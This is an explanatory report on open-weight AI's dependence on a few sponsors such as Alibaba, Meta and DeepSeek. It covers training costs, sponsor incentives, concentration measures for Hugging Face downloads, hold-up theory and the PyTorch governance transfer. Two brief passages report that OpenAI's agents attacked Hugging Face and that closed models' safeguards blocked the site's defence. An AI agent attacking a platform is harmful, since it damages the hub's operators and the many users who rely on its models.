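# Dependence of open-weight AI on a few corporate sponsors and what it means for safety

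## What open-weight models are and why companies pay for them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though the training data is usually not released. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed, so customers can reach them only through an app or a paid connection (an API). Many firms, universities and hobbyists build on open-weight models, but few companies train the originals. A sponsor is a company that pays to train such a model, gives it away, and decides whether there will be another. Everyone who uses these models, including safety researchers, therefore depends on choices that a few firms make for business reasons.

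### What a download contains

A language model is a very long series of arithmetic operations. It converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and a modest amount of code to run them has a working copy of the model.

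Open-weight models range from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion (Gillin, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model is a 2-gigabyte file that fits on a phone. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model in the world when it came out in July 2026 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026). Anyone may legally download and run K3, but at the same precision it takes up 5.6 terabytes and needs a cluster of specialised servers to run.

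Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines and keep their data there. They can also train it further, compress it or share it, within the terms of the licence. The sponsor cannot switch the copy off. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares this to owning property, whereas a company grants access to a closed model temporarily and on its own conditions. This difference can matter at short notice. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) recounts an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face tried to use closed frontier models in its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

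What the copy does not include is an account of how the model came to be. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software, has written a definition for AI that draws the line here. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and to make that possible the developer must supply:

- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
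- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

A fully open model is one that meets this standard or comes close. The standard does not require developers to release all their training data. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Initiative explains that a developer may withhold data that the law forbids sharing, such as medical records, but must describe it in detail. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the training data itself. He also notes that openness is a spectrum, with NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle because the company releases much of their data but not all.

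Few prominent models pass either test. When volunteers tried out the Initiative's definition, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit labs, passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the required data recipe. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together, but the models most people build on come from companies that don't release the recipe.

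Without the data and code, an outsider who finds a fault in a model cannot trace it to its origin or rebuild the model without it. The Open Source Initiative's claim that weights alone confine outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning" is less convincing, because people have done more than that with them, as the next example shows.

### From base model to user

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. With 671 billion parameters, it was too big for most people to run, so DeepSeek also trained much smaller models to imitate it by learning from its output, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek built these from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, and they ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

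One of the Qwen versions, for example, is DeepSeek's derivative (reworked version) of Alibaba's base model, Qwen 2.5. Most of its knowledge of language and the world comes from Alibaba's training run. DeepSeek put the derivative on Hugging Face, a hub where people can download models. Other people there compress it to fit on a laptop or fine-tune it (train it a little further) for a special purpose, and a user may download one of those copies instead of DeepSeek's. Several parties then stand between the user and Alibaba, and all of their work depends on Alibaba's release.

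Engineers often use "base model" only for a model that has not been trained to follow instructions. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* uses "true base models" in this sense. The broader meaning, any released model that others build on, suits the question of dependence better because people build on chat models too.

Open-weight AI also depends on Hugging Face, the hub where sponsors publish their models. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, says the platform has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and in September 2026 it agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). NVIDIA promises to keep the platform open to everyone, but once the sale closes, it will both sponsor open-weight models and own the platform where other sponsors publish theirs.

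### Why training costs so much more than adapting

Arcee AI, an American start-up, used to make all its money by adapting other companies' models for customers such as SK Telecom, according to Data Phoenix's *Arcee AI released a 400B parameter open source Llama 4 Maverick challenger*. It then decided to stop relying on those models and trained its own base model, with 400 billion parameters. The Decoder reports that training this one model took 2,048 of NVIDIA's B300 chips 33 days and cost roughly $20 million, about half of all the venture capital Arcee had ever raised.

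The gap comes from the amount of text. As a rule of thumb, the computing needed for training grows with the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed. Arcee's model was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens, which is a lot for fine-tuning, would use the same number of parameters but 17,000 times fewer tokens. At Arcee's average cost per token, that run would cost about $1,200. This estimate excludes staff, data preparation and failed attempts, and heavier kinds of adaptation, such as long reinforcement learning, can cost far more. Even so, fine-tuning would have to be very expensive to close a gap of four orders of magnitude.

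$20 million is at the low end. Published training costs tend to cover only the final run. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that a $4.6 million figure circulating for the company's Kimi K2 Thinking model was not official and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost, according to *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025). Buying the expertise costs even more. NVIDIA is paying $6 billion to license the start-up Poolside's model-building technology and is hiring more than 100 of its engineers to produce a competitive open-weight model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026).

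Companies also have to keep spending to release new models. Lambert's timeline shows that Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Arcee shows that a small firm can enter the field, but keeping up that pace takes either another large business or very patient investors, which is why there are so few sponsors.

### Who pays, and what they get for it

Developers of closed models earn money directly from API fees, subscriptions and charges for customisation. A sponsor of an open-weight model gives up part of that income because anyone can run the model without paying the sponsor. Most sponsors cover the cost from other sources.

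| Sponsor | Country | Open-weight family | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud computing |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Money from its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer; API fees |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | API fees and subscriptions, plus venture capital |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM | API fees and installations for clients, plus money from shareholders |
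| Meta | United States | Llama, Muse | Advertising |
| Google | United States | Gemma | Advertising |
| NVIDIA | United States | Nemotron | Chips |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss | Subscriptions and API fees |
| Mistral | France | Mistral, Mixtral | Business contracts and API fees |

Reflection AI, an American start-up that set out in 2025 to build open-weight models, lives on venture capital.

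Whether it makes sense for a company to give away a model depends on what else the company sells. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, has objected, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

Alibaba sells cloud computing, which complements AI models because people want more computers to run models on when the models get cheaper. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses Alibaba's Qwen as its main example. The weights are free, and Alibaba Cloud charges for running them. Alibaba markets Qwen as an "AI operating system" for business, with the paid services on top. Customers who run Qwen on their own hardware or on a competitor's cloud pay Alibaba nothing, and Alibaba would lose this motive if most users did so.

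NVIDIA is in a more comfortable position because it sells chips to nearly everyone who runs a model, whoever made it. Chen Jing, an analyst whom Tao quotes, says that the more widely models spread, the more chips NVIDIA sells. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, instead emphasizes the national interest and says the AI race will depend on whether America builds an open ecosystem that reaches every sector. The two accounts are compatible, since such an ecosystem would need chips. NVIDIA's commercial motive weakens if open models come to run mostly on other companies' chips, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that Chinese developers already tune their models for the chips they can get at home.

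In Meta's case, Lambert cites an old software maxim that big companies want to "commoditize their complements", meaning that they try to make whatever their own product relies on cheap and plentiful. If good models are free, no rival can charge Meta for one. Li Daili (2026) recounts in *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* ("Why are open weights the engine of AI innovation?") that Mark Zuckerberg has said he does not want to repeat Meta's dependence on Apple in mobile phones. Free models also do not harm advertising, which is where Meta's money comes from.

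A free release probably damages the largest rivals less than this reasoning suggests, though. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that customers buy a service, that the weights are only one part of it, and that publishing them gives away none of the rest. The most exposed companies are other start-ups that sell a near-frontier model at near-frontier prices and have little else to offer.

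A sponsor also loses its reason to undercut rivals once it has a leading model of its own to sell. Li expects challengers to open their models to catch up and leaders to tighten access. Habibi (2025), as summarised in *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), offers some evidence that the incentive to release may fall as a model's quality nears the frontier. Meta kept its first Muse model closed when it launched the model in spring 2026.

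Jamison and Yu themselves are interested in a slower reward, winning developers. They cite Zuckerberg again, this time for the view that the main reason to release Llama was to gain market share and grow an ecosystem around Meta. Their economic model has two stages. First, each owner picks a degree of openness between 0 and 1. Then developers choose which model to build on, and the payoff to a developer is roughly

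A·q + β·O + γ·q·O + α·p

where q is the model's quality, O its openness and p the cost of using it; the γ term allows openness to matter more, or less, for a better model. The higher a model's payoff relative to the alternatives, the larger its share of developers. What developers build and learn then feeds back into the quality of the owner's next model. Using data from Hugging Face, Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and they conclude that long-term gains make up the difference.

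The first half of that result is easier to accept than the second. The method assumes that owners choose openness rationally and uses that choice to estimate how much they value future returns. Anything else that makes a company open its models, such as government encouragement or a founder's convictions, would therefore also be counted as long-term value. If the result is right, a sponsor loses this motive when the feedback stops, or when developers are so committed to its models that it no longer needs to attract them.

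Recruiting is the motive with the weakest evidence. Meinhardt and colleagues say that open releases help researchers at Chinese labs gain credibility in the global AI community. It may follow that good researchers prefer such employers, but none of the sponsors mentions hiring in the statements above. A lab that could attract the same people with pay or computing power would not need to release its models openly to recruit them.

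Start-ups more urgently need someone to cover their losses in the meantime. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early 2026, while its latest two funding rounds brought in more than $1.2 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). This suggests that investors are paying for much of what Moonshot gives away. The Chinese state may be paying for some of it too, but accounts differ. RedMonk writes that China helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu through vehicles such as an $8 billion national AI fund. Meinhardt and colleagues, writing nine months earlier and in more detail, found that support had mostly taken the form of a favourable environment, and that DeepSeek rose with little direct state help, if any. They also warn that Beijing could change its mind. In August 2026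 DeepSeek raised its API prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla records as the first list-price rise for an open model.

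## What it means to depend on a sponsor, and how to measure it

Users depend on a sponsor when its models account for a large share of their use, the substitutes are poor, and switching is difficult. Most published figures cover only the share, because downloads are easy to count. Three invented cases show why the share alone can mislead.

A sponsor can dominate the market without its users depending on it much. Suppose sponsor A accounts for 80% of all use and sponsor B for 20%, but B's model is just as good and runs on the same software. If A stopped releasing models, its users would lose a few days moving to B.

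Now suppose ten developers each have a tenth of all use, and all ten made their models by fine-tuning A's base model. If A stops releasing base models, all ten lose the source of their next model at once. How badly this hurts them depends on how good the other base models are and how much work it takes to redo the fine-tuning. Use should be counted by base model as well as by developer, because a count by developer alone would suggest healthy competition and miss this risk.

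Finally, suppose A has closed its AI lab, but half of all users still run its last model. They keep their access rights, the permission to use, change and share what A has already released. But they can no longer count on A to use its control rights, the power to decide what happens next. A firm that sorts invoices with the old model may need nothing more from A. A firm that needs fixes, or a model that knows about this year's events, did depend on A and is now worse off. Market share figures don't distinguish between these two firms.

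### Three ways to measure concentration

Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), or concentration index, which is the sum of squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one supplier's share, written as a fraction. The index is 1 if one supplier has everything and close to 0 if many suppliers have small, equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value, which is easier to picture than the index.

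The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, compares each supplier with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / 2n

where n is the number of suppliers. It is 0 if all shares are equal and approaches 1 if one supplier out of many has nearly everything.

The elephant factor, a measure from open source software, is the smallest number of organisations that together account for at least half of the activity.

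Imagine 100 downloads. Sponsor A's base model gets 40 of them, three community derivatives of it get 10 each, B's model gets 20 and C's gets 10. The results depend on who gets the credit for the derivatives:

| | Counted by uploader | Credited to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Concentration index | 0.16 + 0.04 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.24 | 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 |
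| Equivalent number of equal suppliers | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Elephant factor | 2 (A and B) | 1 (A) |
| Gini coefficient | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Crediting the base model is better for judging what would happen if A stopped, but it understates what the makers of derivatives add. For example, the version of Qwen that DeepSeek distilled from its own reasoning model would count entirely as Alibaba's.

The Gini coefficient is the least useful of the three measures here. If two sponsors each have half the market, the coefficient is 0, even though losing either would be a disaster. If a thousand hobbyists then upload models that nobody downloads, it rises to nearly 1, while the other two measures don't change. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* ("Over the past seven months, American open models copied China's homework") reports that 85.6% of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that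 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

### Who gets the downloads on Hugging Face

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal logs to trace 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining models account for 97.6% of all downloads.

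For their main results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. Their example is vLLM, a program for running models, which downloads Meta's small OPT-125M in its routine tests. The filter removes a lot of noise, but it also removes real use of older models, so it would miss users who still depend on a sponsor's old models after the sponsor leaves.

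Some of their results use "recursive attribution", which credits a derivative's downloads to the developer of its base model, as in the right-hand column above.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues put the concentration index in 2021 at around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. Those two values are probably swapped, since merging developers into countries can only raise the index. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of people published adaptations of it. Concentration fell sharply, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%. In 2025, concentration started to rise again for models, developers and countries. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of downloads in the year to August 2025.

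Other publications have misquoted another of their figures. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open source, writes that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of downloads, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim. The number appears to come from a sample in which Longpre and colleagues took the top 200 models in each of 265 weeks, for a total of 2,875 different models. That is still only 0.15% of the models on the hub at the time, so the Initiative is still right to worry that when so much reuse starts from so few models, their developers' decisions become defaults for everyone downstream.

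The ranking of uploaders for the year to August 2025 looks much less concentrated. Adding up its shares gives an elephant factor of 9. But the top uploader, lmstudio-community, repackages other developers' models to run efficiently on ordinary computers. It has 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it accounts for more than 22%.

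If lmstudio-community disappeared, others could convert the same weights, and many already do. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format popular for running models at home. The Qwen team made only 54 of them. Repackagers are therefore easy to replace, but they all depend on someone else to train new models.

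### Language models are more concentrated

Longpre and colleagues include everything from image generators to small text classifiers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers only about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. It combines Hugging Face data with figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and records how many tokens each one processes.

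| What Lambert and Brand count | Leader | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 | Qwen | 46% |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen | 69% |
| Downloads of models under 10 billion parameters | Qwen | 44% |
| Downloads of models over 250 billion parameters | DeepSeek | 47% |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31% |

The 46% is Qwen's 942 million downloads divided by a total of 2.04 billion. Meta's Llama is second with 476 million. Together they account for more than half of downloads, so the elephant factor is 2. Lambert and Brand also give a total of "over 3 billion" for the models they track, which would put Qwen below a third, but the smaller total matches their regional figures.

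The elephant factor for new derivatives is 1, because Qwen alone accounts for 69% of them. That share and Meta's 11% are enough to bring the concentration index to 0.49, close to the 0.54 of the worked example. Qwen's 69% may be a peak, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that same month. Qwen's share has been at least 40% since May 2025, with Meta and Google at about 10% each. It was 1% in January 2024, so a model family can come to dominate this market within two years, and presumably can lose that position as quickly.

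Hugging Face published its own count in August, in *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*. News reports soon confused it with a larger count from Alibaba. According to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models on its hub in 2026, while Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion in an emailed statement. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, and Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. For example, Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, attributes the 3 billion figure to Hugging Face.

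Alibaba's numbers could be correct, since they may include downloads from its own hub, ModelScope, which Hugging Face cannot see. The totals also depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted 113,000 models in the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Still, nobody outside Alibaba can check the company's larger totals, so Hugging Face's counts are the ones to use.

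Qwen leads comfortably on those as well. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports 418 million downloads on the hub in 2026 for Google and 227 million for Meta. According to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Google has 82,506 derivatives and Qwen gains 180 to 210 a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) ("Hugging Face report: Chinese models lead open-source AI, 2 to 5 months behind closed models") reports that Qwen had more than 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that pace.

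### Do independent developers make sponsors less important?

Longpre and colleagues found that unaffiliated individuals' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2023 to 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from about 70% to 37%. Hugging Face's spring report adds that people who adapt and redistribute models now have a meaningful influence on what ordinary users can run. Readers could take these changes to mean that corporate sponsors matter less than they used to.

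But these percentages group models by uploader. In the worked example, community developers have 30% of downloads, and all of their models were adapted from A's. Large companies upload derivatives too. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, including versions that chipmakers had converted for their own hardware. If counted by uploader, these models would look like evidence of American independence.

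A better argument for the independents is that developers outside the top 20 still have more than half of downloads when Longpre and colleagues apply recursive attribution. But that share probably overstates these developers' independence. The researchers mapped which model derives from which only for their sample of 2,875 popular models, so many smaller derivatives may still count as original work. The share also covers every kind of model, and text generation made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. Small classifiers and image tools cost far less to train than a large language model.

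So the independents' gains are real for open models in general, at least up to August 2025. Lambert and Brand's figures on derivatives are more relevant to language models, and most people making those derivatives start from Qwen.

### What downloads leave out

A company that downloads Kimi K3 once and serves it to a million customers adds one download, while an automated test that fetches a tiny model every hour adds 24 a day on a raw counter. This helps explain why, in Hugging Face's summer figures, models below 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and models above 100 billion for 1%. The AI Wire reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps search engines compare texts, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, almost as many as the whole Qwen family.

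Reports count downloads so differently that their totals do not belong in one chart. Longpre and colleagues found 2.2 billion downloads for the entire hub over five years, while Hugging Face's summer count for Qwen alone is nearly as high after a few months. Removing repeat downloads probably accounts for much of the discrepancy.

OpenRouter comes closer to measuring use because it counts the tokens that models process. But its customers are a small and unusual group, and Longpre and colleagues chose not to use it partly because its figures favour models that have no API elsewhere. Neither source captures private installations. Derivative counts can be wrong because they rely on uploaders to name the base model correctly. Lambert and Brand discard derivatives with five downloads or fewer, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024.

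Even a perfect count of use would measure only one of the three conditions for dependence. The evidence on the other two is more limited, and it mostly suggests that users have alternatives.

Someone who needs a large open model for coding has at least two sponsors to choose from. 凤凰网 reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Among smaller models, Qwen appears throughout Lambert and Brand's download tables but is rarely the only serious option. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ranks first among models with 10 to 50 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B ranks first among those with 7 to 9 billion.

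Switching seems to be easiest for people who use models through a service. In OpenRouter data that cover only the ten most used models, Meta's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter customers can often switch by changing a model's name in their code. People who adapt models moved away from Meta more slowly. Its share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and was still 11% a year and a half later.

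The training run is a minor expense for them, judging by the estimate of about $1,200 for fine-tuning Arcee's model on 1 billion tokens. Testing the new model and fitting it into existing software probably cost more. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 18% named difficulty comparing models as an obstacle to using open ones, and 18% named difficulty integrating them. The survey asked about obstacles in general, so it doesn't measure what switching models costs.

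Dependence on Alibaba is therefore most plausible among people who fine-tune small language models. People who use large models through an API depend much less on any one sponsor, even when DeepSeek's share is high.

However, substitutes can fail together. TNW reports that Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Lambert and Brand attribute 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 to Chinese base models, and 72.7% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January to Chinese models. DeepSeek and Kimi are good substitutes for Qwen if Alibaba changes its business strategy, but they are of little help if the Chinese government restricts all three. For that risk, it makes more sense to treat the Chinese sponsors as a single supplier.

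### Everyone depends on the hub

Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek compete, but they all distribute their models through Hugging Face, so having more sponsors would not help if Hugging Face failed.

The hub's power is easiest to see with a developer that has no corporate sponsor. Ai2, the non-profit behind the fully open OLMo models, still needs somewhere to host its files. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage, to nearly two petabytes, and lifting the standard limits on how fast people can download its files. This helps Ai2, but Hugging Face sets those terms and could change them later.

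The hub's results on the three conditions are also mixed. Its share of distribution is clearly large, although nobody has published a reliable figure across all hubs. ModelScope is a substitute, and anyone whose licence permits it can host a copy of the weights. How hard it is to switch depends on preparation. If Hugging Face went offline for a week, a company with its own copy would barely be affected, but software that fetches a model from the hub whenever it starts would stop working. The very high download counts of some small, old models suggest that a lot of software does this.

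A security failure would be worse than an outage. OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face once. An attacker who replaced model files there could reach the users of many sponsors at the same time, and anyone moving to another hub in a hurry would have to tell genuine copies from altered ones. NVIDIA's planned purchase adds a commercial risk, since one sponsor would set the storage and download terms for its competitors.

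Researchers who want to measure dependence also need the hub's cooperation. Longpre and colleagues used its internal logs, and Lambert and Brand got their older data from its staff. Longpre and colleagues kept only models that were still public when they collected the data, so if a sponsor had deleted a popular model before then, the model's downloads would be missing from all five years of the record.

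## What a sponsor controls: releases, licences and direction

People who have downloaded Llama have access rights, so they may go on using it, but Meta kept the control rights. Meta alone decides whether there will be another Llama model, what it will be able to do, when it comes out and who may use it. Hugging Face can make a model harder to download, but it can't decide whether the sponsor releases another.

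Access rights are enough for many users. Control rights matter more to those who spend money now expecting the sponsor to keep cooperating, because they face a danger economists call hold-up.

### How hold-up works

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore worked out the theory in the 1980s. It starts from the observation that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. Suppose a small chip maker wants its chips to run a popular AI program that another company sponsors.

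1. The chip maker pays engineers to write software that connects its chips to the program.
2. Something happens that no contract covered. For example, the sponsor starts to make chips of its own.
3. The sponsor has the control rights, so it can threaten to drop support for the chip maker's product unless it gets a share of the proceeds.
4. The chip maker has already spent the money, and the connecting software is useless for anything else, so it gives in.

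A sensible chip maker sees this coming and invests less in the first place. Here is an invented example, in which the sponsor can extract half of the value that the investment creates:

| | Small investment | Full investment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 million | $6 million |
| Value created | $6 million | $12 million |
| Chip maker's profit if the terms hold | $4 million | $6 million |
| Chip maker's profit if the sponsor takes half the value | $1 million | $0 |

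The full investment creates more value after costs, but a chip maker that expects to lose half of the value will choose the small one. If the sponsor could commit in advance to a fixed fee of $4 million, the chip maker would choose the full investment and earn $2 million, and the sponsor would get $4 million instead of $3 million. But a promise about fees doesn't prevent the sponsor from later changing the terms in other ways.

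The sponsor doesn't have to intend any of this. If the chip maker thinks hold-up will happen with probability p, it expects to earn $(6 − 6p) million from the full investment and $(4 − 3p) million from the small one. The full investment is better only if p is below two-thirds.

The result also depends on the chip maker's outside option, which is what its investment would be worth without the sponsor's cooperation. If the two companies split the gains from cooperating equally, the chip maker earns

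½(V + w) − c

where V is the value with cooperation, w the value without it, and c the cost. In the table, w is zero. If two-thirds of the value would survive a break with the sponsor, the full investment earns $4 million and the small one $3 million, so the chip maker invests fully. Hold-up therefore deters companies whose investment only works with the sponsor's help much more than companies that could use it elsewhere.

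### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

PyTorch is the software that most AI researchers use to build and train neural networks. Meta released it as open source in 2017, and Meta's employees have written about 70% of the changes since. Anyone could copy and modify PyTorch, but only Meta employees could approve changes to the official version. Meta could also decide on its own to stop supporting another company's chips.

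In September 2022, Meta transferred PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open source projects. NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft got seats on the new foundation's board. The licence stayed the same, so the transfer changed who controlled PyTorch without changing anyone's right to access it. Yue and Nagle (2025) used this unusual event in *Igniting Innovation* to test whether Meta's control had kept other companies from contributing.

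A study of PyTorch examined the changes that 4,138 people made to it between April 2020 and September 2023. It used email addresses and online profiles to identify each person's employer, and recorded the months in which each person contributed. Of these contributors, 1,402 worked for Meta and 569 for other companies.

If companies had feared hold-up, chip makers should have responded most to the change, because they need the official version of PyTorch to keep supporting their hardware. App developers and cloud providers mostly need PyTorch to go on working as it does, and the licence already lets them keep using it.

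Yue and Nagle treat April to September 2022 as a transition period, because Meta had told a few companies about its plans by then. Their regressions imply the following chances that a contributor was active in a given month:

| Contributors | Before April 2022 | Transition | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
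| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle report that outside companies' participation rose by about 25%, but they divide the increase by the later, higher level. Relative to the earlier level, it rose by about 35%. Either way, the difference from unaffiliated contributors after the change is not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

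The result for chip makers is much stronger. Their participation roughly doubled, and the increase is statistically significant against every comparison group. Other companies did not contribute more than before, which is what the theory predicts.

Meta's participation fell sharply after the announcement, but from an unusually high level. It was clearly lower than in the year before the transition, although it had hardly changed compared with the two years before the transition as a whole. The abstract of an earlier version, Nagle (2024), calls the decrease "significant", while the 2025 draft calls it small. Overall activity on PyTorch barely grew, because Meta's employees did less as outsiders did more. But outside companies tended to do less in the parts of PyTorch where Meta cut back, so they didn't simply take over its work.

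The theory could also explain Meta's retreat. A company that can no longer steer a project has less reason to pay for it, so giving control to outsiders shifts some of the incentive to invest to them without necessarily increasing the total. But Meta chose when to give up control, and may already have planned to spend less on PyTorch.

The hardest problem for the study is that ChatGPT came out two months after the announcement and made every chip maker more interested in AI. Yue and Nagle therefore compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, Google's competing software, whose governance did not change. Chip makers' contributions to TensorFlow did not rise relative to those of other companies, which rules out a boom that affected both projects equally as the explanation. But PyTorch was already the favourite of AI researchers, so the boom could have given chip makers more reason to support it than TensorFlow.

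Two details support the hold-up explanation. NVIDIA was the only big chip maker that contributed less after the change. It also had the least to fear, because Meta could hardly have dropped support for the most popular AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon joined the board without contributing more, so a board seat alone doesn't seem to explain the increase.

Day-to-day work changed surprisingly little. The same people stayed in charge of technical decisions, and in mid-2024 Meta employees were still the only people who could approve changes. Chip makers may have cared mainly that Meta could no longer overrule everyone else on strategy.

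The study covers one project and one change of control, and it has no comparison group that the change clearly left untouched, so it can't provide a reliable estimate of the effect's size. It also counts contributions without judging their quality, so it doesn't show whether PyTorch became better or more secure. Still, the results make it plausible that a sponsor's control deters contributions from companies without a good alternative, even when the software is free.

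### Who is exposed when the product is a model

Outsiders could send Meta improvements to PyTorch, but they can't contribute to model weights in the same way, because the sponsor produces each new model in its own training run. They invest instead in everything around the model, such as hardware support, fine-tuning, tests and products.

A chip maker that optimises its hardware for one model family's design is in much the same position as it was with PyTorch. A company that has fine-tuned a Qwen model is better off, because its fine-tuned model will keep working whatever Alibaba does. If the company needs a newer model, it can switch to another sponsor's and keep much of its investment by reusing its training examples and tests.

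Companies that sell access to open-weight models are more exposed. They buy servers and attract customers expecting to offer the next model too. The sponsor can wait until this business has grown, then demand a share of the revenue in the next model's licence. The company can switch to another sponsor's model only if its customers will accept it.

### What the sponsor decides alone

Meta's Muse Spark shows how much a sponsor decides before the public can download a model. When Meta launched it in April 2026, it kept the weights closed and offered a private API preview to selected users, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta described the model then as unsuitable for open release, according to RedMonk. Version 1.2 followed in August. In September Meta released version 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin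 (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a version it had already replaced, under the name Muse Spark Open. A few days earlier, it had also launched stronger closed models called Muse Wonder, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). People who wanted to run Muse Spark on their own machines had to wait six months for a model that was no longer Meta's best.

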